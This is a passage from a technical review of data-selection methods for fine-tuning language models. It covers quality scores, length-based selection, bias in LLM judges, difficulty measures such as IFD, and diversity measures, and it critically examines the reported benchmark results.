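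Liu and colleagues first tested the quality score by itself. They chose 6,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000 fairly good ones and from a weaker pool of 100,000, and trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. They evaluated the results with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades the model's answers from 1 to 10.

| Selection rule | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---:|---:|
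| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT grade, 50,000 candidates | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA quality score, 50,000 candidates | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA quality score, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |

AlpaGasus-style grading did worse than random selection on both pools. DEITA's score did better, but on the weaker pool, taking the longest answers worked just as well.

The complete method scored 6.46 on the better pool. Its gains over random selection were modest. With 10,000 examples, it averaged 64.3 on four tests with fixed answers, compared with 60.1 for random selection. Most of that lead came from a 13-point gain on MMLU, and without MMLU the averages were 65.5 and 64.4. With LLaMA-2, the four-test averages were 62.7 and 61.3.

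### Keeping the longest answers

Two papers from early 2024 used length as a selection rule. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a model already knows that Paris is the capital of France, an example that says so teaches it nothing, so selection should favor examples written in a humanlike manner. Detail is one part of that manner, and length is an easy way to measure detail.

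Shen fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and compared the result with a model trained on the 1,000 answers ChatGPT graded highest. GPT-4 preferred the long-answer model in 63% of cases and the top-graded one in 20%. Training on the longest answers also beat training on the top-graded ones in Dolly and, narrowly, in the WizardLM dataset.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same experiment and added a comparison with LIMA. The model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers won 46% of comparisons with the model trained on LIMA's hand-picked set and lost 28%. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded most of those long answers at only 3.5, well under the AlpaGasus cutoff, so a filter for accuracy would have removed most of the set that produced the preferred model.

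Choosing the longest examples didn't always give the best results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, training on the top-graded examples from Evol-Instruct gave a win rate of 4.3%, compared with 4.1% for the longest ones. With Llama-2-13B, LIMA gave 5.6%, compared with 4.8% for the longest Alpaca answers. Rewriting the answers helped more than any of these choices. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo improve the 1,000 long answers, the win rate of Llama-2-7B rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, and the model's own answers got slightly shorter.

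### Do judges just like long answers?

One objection is that a model trained on long answers will write long answers, and models used as judges reward length whether or not it helps. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) confirms this bias by comparing a GPT-4 model with its own standard answers. Asking the model to be concise cut its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

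Their remedy is a regression that separates length from the other reasons for a win. In simplified notation, the predicted probability that model $m$ beats the baseline on instruction $x$ is

$$\operatorname{logistic}\left(a_m + \phi_m \tanh(\Delta / s) + c_{m,x}\right)$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general advantage, $\Delta$ the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $c_{m,x}$ an adjustment for the instruction. Setting $\Delta$ to zero in the fitted formula and averaging over the instructions estimates the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

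With this control, the GPT-4 model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The control doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% when the requested length changed.

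Zhao and colleagues published before length control existed, so their AlpacaEval figures are uncorrected. Llama-2-7B scored 3.2% when fine-tuned on the longest Alpaca answers and 2.7% when fine-tuned on the top-graded ones, but the long-answer model wrote more than twice as much. Length control raised the score of the original Alpaca model, which also writes short answers, from 2.6% to 5.9%. A much smaller correction could reverse the long-answer model's half-point lead.

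Their other checks are more convincing. When they forced the competing models to write longer answers, or prompted all the models towards similar lengths, the judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. It also beat LIMA while writing answers of similar length. People told to ignore length preferred it to the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons, though they did not compare it with LIMA or with the model trained on top-graded examples. Shen's own check was weaker because it covered only 50 comparisons that the long-answer model had won. It found four in which GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed.

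Tests with fixed answers don't need a judge, and the two papers' results on them differ. On seven such tests, Shen's model averaged 49.9 when trained on long answers, compared with 48.1 when trained on top-graded examples and 47.9 on random ones. Zhao and colleagues found that training on the longest or the top-graded examples worked about equally well, each scoring roughly a point above the pretrained model, while LIMA scored nearly three points above it. So long answers had an advantage over LIMA only when judges did the scoring.

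Judge bias therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but it probably exaggerates it. Selecting by length seems most useful when a pool contains many answers with little detail, as Alpaca does. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it added 0.7 points over random selection on the weaker pool and only 0.1 on the better one. All of these experiments used models from 2023 and pools of about 300,000 examples or fewer. Ivison and colleagues found that many published rules fail on large pools, so these results are a poor guide to selecting from a pool of millions.

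### When the grader and the judge are related

The evidence for AlpaGasus is partly circular. One OpenAI model wrote the answers, another graded them, and a third judged the models trained on them. If the three share a bias, such as toward a certain layout, the grader will select answers with that layout and the judge will score the resulting models higher, even if users don't care about it.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a closely related effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged the students. The leakage score compares two teachers and their students. It is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, averaged over the two students. For example, if a student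 wins 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, its average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was largest for the smallest student models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn surface features such as format. If so, this effect is a particular problem for selection research, because so much of it uses small models.

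This experiment varied which model wrote the answers, whereas a selection experiment varies how they are chosen. When two rules draw on a single-teacher pool such as Alpaca, the same model wrote every subset, so leakage from the author should largely cancel out, but leakage from the grader does not. Chen and colleagues repeated their selection with Claude 2 as the grader and still beat full-data Alpaca on three of four test sets. Zhao and colleagues got the same result from Google's PaLM 2 as from GPT-4. However, using a grader from another company helps only if the two companies' models favour different qualities in answers. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favours its own students, or that both favour the same qualities.

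## Difficulty as a reason to choose an example

A difficulty score measures how badly the model to be trained predicts an example's answer, or how often it fails the task. The score therefore varies from model to model, unlike a quality score. Most difficulty-based rules choose the hardest examples, on the view that a model learns most from what it cannot yet do.

### The main scores

The simplest difficulty score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The earlier answer "The cats are drinking" has an average loss of 0.83 per token, so its perplexity is 2.29. Selection rules that use perplexity choose the examples with the highest values.

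Confidence and variability follow an example through training. They come from *Dataset Cartography* (2020), a paper on classification, and Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, adapted them to language models. Let $q_e$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens after epoch $e$, where an epoch is one pass over the data. This equals 1 divided by the perplexity. Over $E$ epochs, confidence $\mu$ and variability $\sigma$ are

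$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} q_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(q_e - \mu)^2}$$

If $q_e$ rises from 0.44 to 0.70 to 0.90 over three epochs, confidence is 0.68 and variability is 0.19. An answer whose $q_e$ stays near 0.05 throughout has low confidence and almost no variability. Either low confidence or high variability can count as difficulty, so the two scores can pick quite different examples.

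*Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020) also measures difficulty over the course of training. At several checkpoints, it computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input, which is how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. An example's score is the variance of this gradient across the checkpoints. In a toy problem with two clusters of points, the points closest to the boundary between the clusters scored highest.

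Pointwise usable information (PVI), from *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), compares two fine-tuned copies of one model. The copy $g$ trains on the examples as they are, and the copy $g_\varnothing$ trains on the same answers with the instructions left blank:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g(y \mid x) - \log_2 g_\varnothing(y)$$

If the instruction raises the probability of the answer from 1/8 to 1/2, the PVI is 2 bits. An example with a low PVI is hard, because even a model trained on the task predicts the answer little better with the instruction than without it.

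Computing perplexity takes one pass of an existing model over each example. The other four scores require training a model on the whole pool first, so they save no compute if the aim is to train only one model. Pandia and colleagues found that random selection often matched or beat all five scores.

### Instruction-following difficulty

An answer full of rare names is hard to predict whatever question it answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, wanted to separate this from the difficulty of following the instruction. Their score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), divides one loss by another:

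$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

Here $L(y \mid x)$ is the average loss per answer token given the instruction, and $L(y)$ is the same average without the instruction.

Suppose two answers each have an average loss of 2.0 without their instructions. Adding the instructions lowers the loss to 1.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so their IFD scores are 1.8/2.0 = 0.9 and 0.6/2.0 = 0.3. The second instruction already helps the model predict the answer, so the model has little left to learn about following it. The first instruction barely helps, so the rule ranks that example higher. An IFD above 1 means that the instruction makes the answer harder to predict. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the instruction and answer are mismatched, and discard the example.

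That filter misses some errors, which may include the earlier pool example that gives 2³ + 3² as 11 instead of 17. Suppose "11" has a loss of 3.0 alone and 2.8 with the instruction, because the instruction makes numbers in general more likely but not 11 in particular. Its IFD is then 0.93. If the loss of the correct answer falls from 3.0 to 0.3, its IFD is 0.1. The rule then ranks the wrong answer far above the right one, and the cutoff at 1 does not remove it. If the model assigned nearly all its probability to 17, "11" would have a higher loss with the instruction than without it, and the filter would remove the example. The filter therefore mainly catches mistakes that the model could already avoid.

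The full procedure first sorts the pool's instructions into 100 clusters and draws 10 examples from each. One epoch of training on these 1,000 examples gives the model a basic ability to follow instructions. The resulting model then scores the whole pool, and the original pretrained model trains on the examples with the highest scores below 1.

With LLaMA-7B, training on the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD produced a better model than training on all of it. Three people compared the two models on 100 instructions, and by majority vote the 5% model won 49, tied 25 and lost 26. Models trained on random samples of 5%, 10% and 15% did worse than the full-data model, as did models trained on the examples with the highest plain loss. Training on the examples with the lowest IFD gave the worst results. On four tests with fixed answers, the 5% model averaged 52.1, compared with 50.2 for the full-data model,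 but it scored lower on MMLU, at 36.5 compared with 41.7. On the WizardLM dataset, training on the top 10% gave a slightly lower average than training on everything.

Later papers often compute IFD as a ratio of perplexities, $\exp(L(y \mid x) - L(y))$, instead of a ratio of losses. The two versions can rank examples differently. An example with a loss of 3.4 with the instruction and 4.0 without it scores 0.85 as a ratio of losses and 0.55 as a ratio of perplexities. An example with losses of 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.80 and 0.90, so it ranks below the first example by losses but above it by perplexities. Two papers that both use "IFD" may therefore choose different data from the same pool.

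### Do harder examples teach more?

The argument for choosing hard examples has four steps: a model learns little from an example it already answers well, a difficult example contains something it has yet to learn, it can learn this from the available data, and what it learns will help on the test.

The claim about easy examples follows partly from how training works. When the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has magnitude $1 - p$. The gradient for a token with probability 0.99 is therefore a fiftieth of the gradient for a token with probability 0.5. But a small gradient may still be useful, and *Dataset Cartography* reports that easy examples help optimization.

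It is less safe to assume that a difficult example contains something worth learning. In the same paper, the examples that a model got wrong throughout training were often data errors. These examples also have the lowest PVI, so a rule that selects the examples with the lowest PVI will select errors too.

Another problem is that IFD favours open-ended tasks. The most common request was to write a story among the top 5% of Alpaca examples by IFD, and to rewrite a sentence among the bottom 5%. A request for a story leaves most of the wording open, so it can't reduce the loss much even if the model writes excellent stories. Stories are also longer than edited sentences, and judges favour long answers, so some of IFD's success with judges may come from length.

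*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) reports two more weaknesses of IFD. First, an example can score high even when no answer token depends much on the instruction. If the instruction raises the log-probability of every answer token by only 0.01, the perplexity version of IFD is about 0.99, close to the highest score the filter allows. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the instruction changed the log-probability of about 22% of the answer tokens in a GPT-4 version of Alpaca by 0.01 or less. Second, the score can change with the wording even when the task stays the same. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" made the IFD drop sharply.

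One way to make the difficulty score more reliable is to compute it only from the tokens that the instruction affects most. The method then adds small random changes to the numbers that represent the text, and chooses examples whose scores stay high and stable. Training on the 5% of a pool selected this way beat training on the full pool by up to 5.48 points, averaged over eight tests. However, an example with a wrong answer can still have a high and stable score.

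### When to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones

Whether a model can learn from hard examples depends partly on how many examples it has. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) derives this for a perceptron, a classifier that divides its inputs with a flat boundary. The inputs are random, and a hidden boundary determines which of two labels each input gets. A briefly trained classifier estimates how far each example lies from that boundary. Examples close to the boundary are hard, while those far from it are easy because a small error in the boundary's position would not change how they are classified.

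When the initial dataset was small relative to the number of parameters, keeping the easiest examples worked better than keeping the hardest, which did worse than random selection. When the dataset was large, keeping the hardest did much better than random selection. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and hard ones help to place it exactly, which is useful only once the rough position is known. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

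Strict selection also requires an accurate difficulty score. If the boundary used for scoring is 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no benefit, even when the dataset is very large. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. In this model, a score that changes when a word is replaced with a synonym would be a poor basis for discarding 95% of a pool.

Sorscher and colleagues assumed that every label was correct. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, dropped that assumption. They describe selection with a pruning function $q$, which returns 1 for an example to keep and 0 for one to discard. Let $t$ be the example's signed distance from the boundary that the selector uses, and $\alpha$ a threshold that sets how many examples survive:

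$$q_{\text{hard}}(t) = \mathbf{1}[\,|t| \le \alpha\,], \qquad q_{\text{easy}}(t) = \mathbf{1}[\,|t| \ge \alpha\,]$$

Label quality $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the boundary that produced the training labels and the true boundary. The share of wrong labels is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, or about 14% when $\rho = 0.9$.

Their theorem covers the case where data are plentiful, the selector is accurate and the fraction to keep is fixed. Keeping the hardest examples then gives the lowest error if the labels are nearly perfect, while keeping the easiest is best if the labels are poor. This is probably because hard examples lie near the true boundary, where labels are most often wrong. With $\rho = 0.9$, about 42% of labels are wrong at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, but only 2% at a distance of 1.

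Dohmatob and colleagues then varied the fraction kept in simulations, comparing hard examples with random ones. A small set of hard examples worked best only when data were plentiful and the labels were accurate. Otherwise, training on everything was best. They also tested the theory on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using one model both to label the images and to judge their difficulty. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. The additional data also made the labels more accurate, so this test can't separate the effect of data quantity from that of label accuracy.

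Both theories describe a setting far from that of language models. They assume random inputs, two possible labels and a flat boundary, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and writes long answers that can be acceptable in many forms. Dohmatob and colleagues nevertheless use their theory to explain results on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one experiment, training on 1,000 selected problems gave a score of 56.7% on AIME, compared with 53.3% for training on the 59,000 they came from. On the hardest AIME questions, scores mostly rose with more data, from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the difference by treating the model being trained as the source of the labels, and say this source is strong on most problems and weak on the hardest. But in such datasets another, larger model usually writes the solutions, so the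 accuracy of the training answers need not depend on the model being trained. The figures also come from separate papers that used different data.

### Difficulty and the number of training examples

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They measured difficulty by the length of the reference solution, after checking that a strong model solved problems with longer solutions less often. They divided each of three datasets into thirds by difficulty and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third.

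| Dataset | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenR1-Math | MATH-500 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | MATH-500 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience | MMLU | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

Training on the hardest third of examples never gave the best results, and it lowered the science score by 12 points. A further experiment varied difficulty and the number of examples together. At any fixed number of examples, performance rose with difficulty, peaked and then fell, and the peak moved towards harder examples as the training set grew. The stronger 7-billion-parameter model benefited from a wider range of difficulty than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Sorscher and colleagues had varied the size of the pool before selection, while this experiment varied the number of examples selected, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

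To find the cause, Liu, Chen and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with a controlled number of operations. Models trained on easy problems improved on easy tests but got worse on harder ones. Models trained on a small number of very hard problems got worse at every level of difficulty. Their training loss had converged, so they had fitted their examples without learning a method that worked on new problems of the same kind. More data fixed much of the decline in models trained on hard problems, but little of it in those trained on easy ones. A developer therefore has to balance choosing examples the model can learn from against choosing ones that resemble the hardest part of the test.

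The hard examples have longer solutions, so a hard set contains more training tokens than an easier set with the same number of examples. This may exaggerate the value of hard examples in large sets, but it cannot explain why they did worse in small ones.

### Examples that make other tasks easier

Three methods from 2026 try to measure something closer to usefulness than the loss on a single answer. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, put each candidate into the prompt as a worked example and measure how much it lowers the IFD of related tasks. For each candidate, they find its 32 nearest neighbours in the pool, sort them into five clusters and take the most complex instruction from each. With $B$ as this set of five and $a$ as the candidate, the score is

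$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{1 - \cos(a, b)}{2}\,\bigl[\mathrm{IFD}(b) - \mathrm{IFD}(b \mid a)\bigr]$$

The cosine measures similarity of meaning, so helping with a less similar task adds more to an example's score. The method selects the highest-scoring examples, skipping any that are too similar to those already chosen.

Han and Huang fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 10% of each of two data pools. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini, these models beat ones trained on the full data in all four settings, and the method beat ordinary IFD in three of them, by small margins. On IFEval, which checks whether answers meet stated constraints, the full-data models scored higher every time. The main experiments have no random baseline, but in a separate medical test the method beat random selection in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 20 points.

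The paper's rank correlations between difficulty and this kind of influence are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although its abstract states that the correlation is negative. Even so, the hardest examples were barely more likely than others to be the most helpful. In one pool, 10.1% of the hardest tenth also belonged to the most influential tenth, and in the other 14.4% did, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

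### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model may give an answer low probability just because it would have phrased it differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, avoid this by ignoring the pool's answer when they score an instruction. They have the model write five answers with high randomness and turn each into a vector of length 1. One part of the score is the spread of the vectors, $1 - \lVert \bar v \rVert^2$, where $\bar v$ is their average. It is zero when all five vectors are identical. The other part is the share of the variation that lies outside its main direction, which is high when the answers differ in several ways. They add the two parts with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then select the highest-scoring instructions within each of 1,000 clusters.

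The study chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and fine-tuned two models that were already instruction-tuned, with five random seeds per setting. The table gives average scores for reasoning, knowledge and coding.

| Model and pool | Random | IFD | Answer divergence | Whole pool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 50.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 48.0 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 49.6 |
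| Llama-3-8B, CoT | 38.7 | 44.3 | 45.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WizardLM | 64.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoT | 60.1 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 59.4 |

This is good evidence for both rules on pools of this size. IFD beat random selection in five of the six settings, and answer divergence in all six. But answer divergence is sensitive to how it is configured. With Llama-3-8B and Alpaca-GPT4, using either part of its score alone gave about 44, below random selection at 46.1. Using 200 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000 also brought the result slightly below random. The main comparison omits the two models' scores before this extra tuning, so it does not show whether any of the rules improved them. Because the answer divergence score ignores the pool's answer, it can't detect a wrong one.

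### Failures that a second attempt can fix

In *Beyond Correctness*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for problems slightly too hard for the model. Qwen3-8B first attempted each mathematics problem once. If it finished with a wrong answer, it got up to four more attempts, two from scratch and two with its earlier solution in the prompt and a request to check it. A problem was compute-responsive if any of these extra attempts succeeded. Of 12,831 problems, 1,065 (8.3%) were compute-responsive. He, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 616 of its own successful solutions to these problems, and compared the result with fine-tuning on 616 random correct solutions and on 616 solutions to problems it had solved on the first attempt.

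Of 106 held-out problems, the model trained on compute-responsive examples solved 48 (45.3%), compared with 33 (31.1%) for the model trained on randomly selected examples. These problems are the most favourable subset, because the original model had failed all of them but could solve them with more attempts. He and colleagues also used them to choose which training checkpoint to report. A separate test set, which was not used for that choice, includes other kinds of problem as well.

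| Training examples | Recoverable failures (106) | Other failures (257) | Already solved (372) | All (735) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.6 |
| Random | 34.9 | 2.3 | 85.5 | 49.1 |
| Already solved | 30.2 | 2.7 | 87.1 | 49.4 |
| Compute-responsive | 47.2 | 3.9 | 86.3 | 51.8 |

Training on compute-responsive examples kept its advantage on recoverable failures, but the overall gain was only 1.2 points over the original model and 2.7 over random selection. The training fixed about 60 failures but made the model fail about 51 problems it had previously solved. The figure of 85.5 for random selection follows from its other scores.

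Even the 1.2 points depend on the test's mix of problems. Recoverable failures make up 14% of this test but only 8.3% of the pool. If they made up 8.3% of the test, and the other two groups stayed in the same proportion to each other, the fine-tuned model would score about 52% and the original about 54%. The fine-tuned model would still beat random selection by about 2 points.

Some of the recovery probably reflects chance changes in which problems the model solves, rather than learning. A model trained on 616 *incorrect* solutions still solved 29.2% of the first 106 problems, almost as many as the model trained on random correct ones. A fresh attempt at these problems often succeeds, so almost any change to the model will fix some of them. The compute-responsive set did better, averaging 45.6% over three training seeds, compared with 39.3% for already-solved problems. He and colleagues did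 not repeat the random condition with other seeds.

They repeated the process with Llama-3.1-8B, where the compute-responsive set recovered 27.6% of failures, compared with 24.1% for random selection. Only 109 of Llama's 992 compute-responsive problems were also on Qwen's list, and about 80 would be expected by chance. He and colleagues conclude that each model has its own set of recoverable failures. The low overlap could also mean the label is noisy, since one lucky attempt out of four is enough to put a problem on the list.

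## Coverage and diversity of the chosen set

Unlike quality and difficulty, which are properties of single examples, coverage and diversity are properties of a set, so a score given to each example in advance can't measure them. For instance, if a pool holds a hundred near-identical percentage problems with good answers, a rule that ranks by quality will usually take all of them or none.

### Representative sets and diverse sets

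A representative set keeps the proportions of the pool, while a diverse set evens them out so that rare kinds of example appear as often as common ones. Papers use "coverage" and "diversity" for both aims, although the two can require selecting quite different examples.

Suppose 90% of a pool is arithmetic, 10% is letter-writing, and the budget is 100 examples. A representative set has 90 arithmetic problems and 10 letters, while a diverse set has 50 of each. Random selection is representative on average, but a small draw can miss a rare task. A random draw of 10 examples has a 35% chance of including no letters.

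The better set depends on what the model is for. If users will ask for arithmetic nine times out of ten, the pool's proportions are a reasonable guide. If both tasks matter equally, or the model can already do arithmetic, 40 more letters will probably help more than 40 more sums. A pool's proportions often reflect how easily people could collect each kind of data. For example, Open Orca and FLAN make up 94% of the rebuilt Tülu 2 pool, but not because users mostly want academic tasks.

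Most pools have no reliable task labels, so selection rules often turn each example into a vector and group nearby vectors into clusters. *OnceSelect* (2026), which deals with instructions about images, makes the set representative by giving each cluster a share of the budget proportional to its size. According to *MADS* (2026), the most common approach to diversity is to cluster the pool and choose evenly across it. The result then depends on how the algorithm divides the pool. If it splits arithmetic into nine clusters and leaves letters in one, choosing equally from each cluster again gives 90 arithmetic problems and 10 letters.

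### Counting tags

Another way to measure the range of a set is to label what each instruction asks for and count the labels. In *#INSTAG*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT tag the instructions in 17 public datasets without a fixed list of tags. A request for code to run a blog received tags such as "web development" and "error handling".

This produced over 100,000 different tags, many of them variants of one another. Lu and colleagues dropped those that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Merging tags that differed only in spelling or word form reduced these to 7,157, and merging tags with similar meanings reduced them to 6,587. Finally, they combined tags that almost always appeared together, such as "loop" and "for loop".

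InsTag defines a set's diversity as the share of all tags that appear in it at least once, and its complexity as the average number of tags per example. The diversity measure doesn't depend on how often each tag appears. In a pool of arithmetic problems and letters, a set of 99 arithmetic problems and one letter would score the same as an even split, because both sets cover both tags.

To test diversity by itself, Lu and colleagues drew sets of 6,000 examples from a pool of 306,044. They kept the average at about five tags per example and varied the share of tags covered, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each set. Scores on MT-Bench rose with coverage, but only by about a quarter of a point on its ten-point scale, and barely changed between 50% and 90% coverage. A random sample of 6,000 examples already covered 71.9% of the tags.

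Complexity made more difference. A set that covered every tag and averaged 16.6 tags per example scored 6.44, compared with 5.76 for 6,000 random examples. However, 10,000 random examples scored 6.27 and a random half of the pool scored 6.23, so the random 6,000 may have been an unlucky draw. With 10,000 examples, the tag-based method scored only 0.07 higher than random selection.

### Information gain over a graph of tags

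Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG*, suspect that tag counts favour long, multi-turn conversations. Their method uses the same kind of tags but also accounts for how the tags are related, how often each has already appeared, and how good each example is.

MIG builds a graph of tags and links those whose names have a similarity of at least 0.9. Each example adds its quality score to all of its tags, and each tag passes part of what it receives to its neighbours, so a story tagged "fiction" also counts partly towards "fiction writing". A tag with a single neighbour at similarity 0.9 passes on 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of what it receives.

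The information in a set $S$ is then

$$I(S) = \sum_k \phi\Bigl(\Bigl[A \sum_{i \in S} s_i v_i\Bigr]_k\Bigr), \qquad \phi(t) = t^{0.8}$$

where $s_i$ is the quality score of example $i$, $v_i$ marks its tags with ones, $A$ spreads the scores along the links, and $k$ runs over the tags. Because $\phi$ flattens as $t$ grows, each further example of the same kind adds less.

Without the links, an example with a quality score of 4 and one tag adds $4^{0.8} = 3.03$ to the set's information if the tag is new. If the tag already has a total of 100, the example adds only $104^{0.8} - 100^{0.8} = 1.27$, and it would need a quality score of about 9.6 to add 3.03. At each step, MIG estimates these gains and takes the example with the largest. Because the objective is monotone and submodular, greedy selection with exact gains would reach at least 63% of the highest possible information, but this bound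 doesn't guarantee how well the fine-tuned model will perform.

Chen and colleagues chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the published Tülu 3 training set. The table shows averages that give equal weight to six tests with fixed answers and three scored by a judge model.

| Training set | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 939,000 | 53.6 | – | 57.7 |
| Random | 51.8 | 48.5 | 57.3 |
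| InsTag | 51.2 | 49.9 | 58.5 |
| MIG | 55.3 | 51.7 | 59.8 |

MIG beat random selection by 2.5 to 3.5 points, but its objective rewards quality as well as diversity. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with three Qwen3 models, and MIG led by 1.9 to 3.3 points. The average quality score was 4.60 for MIG's set and 3.85 for the random set. The effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set's embeddings spread, was 149 for MIG's set and 156 for the random set. By this measure MIG's set was less diverse, so its lead probably comes more from quality than from diversity.

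Cui and colleagues' own method, which replaces tags with features that a small network learns from embeddings, provides better evidence for coverage. Even without quality scores, it averaged 60.5 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 57.3 for random selection. About one point of that gap comes from an odd result on MMLU, where the random set gave 66.7 and every other chosen set gave about 78. The method also controlled the length of the examples, so coverage may not account for all of the remaining gap.

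### Distance between neighbours

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared 11 existing measures of diversity and proposed another, NovelSum. It adds up the novelty of every example in the set, where the novelty of example $i$ is

$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two examples, and $\pi_i(j)$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$, with the nearest ranked first. The density factor $\sigma(x_j)$ is 1 divided by the sum of the distances from $x_j$ to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

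Dividing each distance by the neighbour's rank gives the nearest neighbours the most weight. Ignoring density, an example with neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 has a novelty of 0.1 + 0.4/2 + 0.6/3 = 0.5. If the nearest neighbour were an exact copy, the novelty would fall by 20%, to 0.4. A plain sum of distances would fall by only 9%, from 1.1 to 1.0.

Density matters because examples in some subjects, such as coding, have similar embeddings but can still teach different things. Where pool examples lie four times closer together, $\sigma$ is four times larger, and with $\beta = 0.5$ each distance gets twice the weight.

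To test the measures, Yang and colleagues built 53 sets of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each. They used several diversity rules, including the duplicate filter from DEITA, but no quality scores. They then correlated each measure with performance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and repeated the test with 25 sets on Qwen-2.5-7B. These are some of the results:

| Measure | What raises it | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
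|---|---|---:|---:|
| NovelSum | Distance from near neighbours, adjusted for density | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Partition entropy | Even numbers across the pool's clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Cluster inertia | Spread around cluster centres | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Facility location | Having a chosen example close to every pool example | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Type-token ratio | Varied words within each example | −0.27 | −0.30 |

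The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, partly because some of the sets contained deliberate duplicates, in the extreme case one example repeated 10,000 times. Such sets train poor models, so any measure that detects copies will get a high correlation from them. The chosen $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also gave the highest correlation of those tested on LLaMA, and setting $\beta$ to 1 reduced it to 0.76. Yang and colleagues got only a modest gain when they used NovelSum to choose data. Their set scored 6.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 for random selection and 6.33 for taking equal numbers from each cluster.

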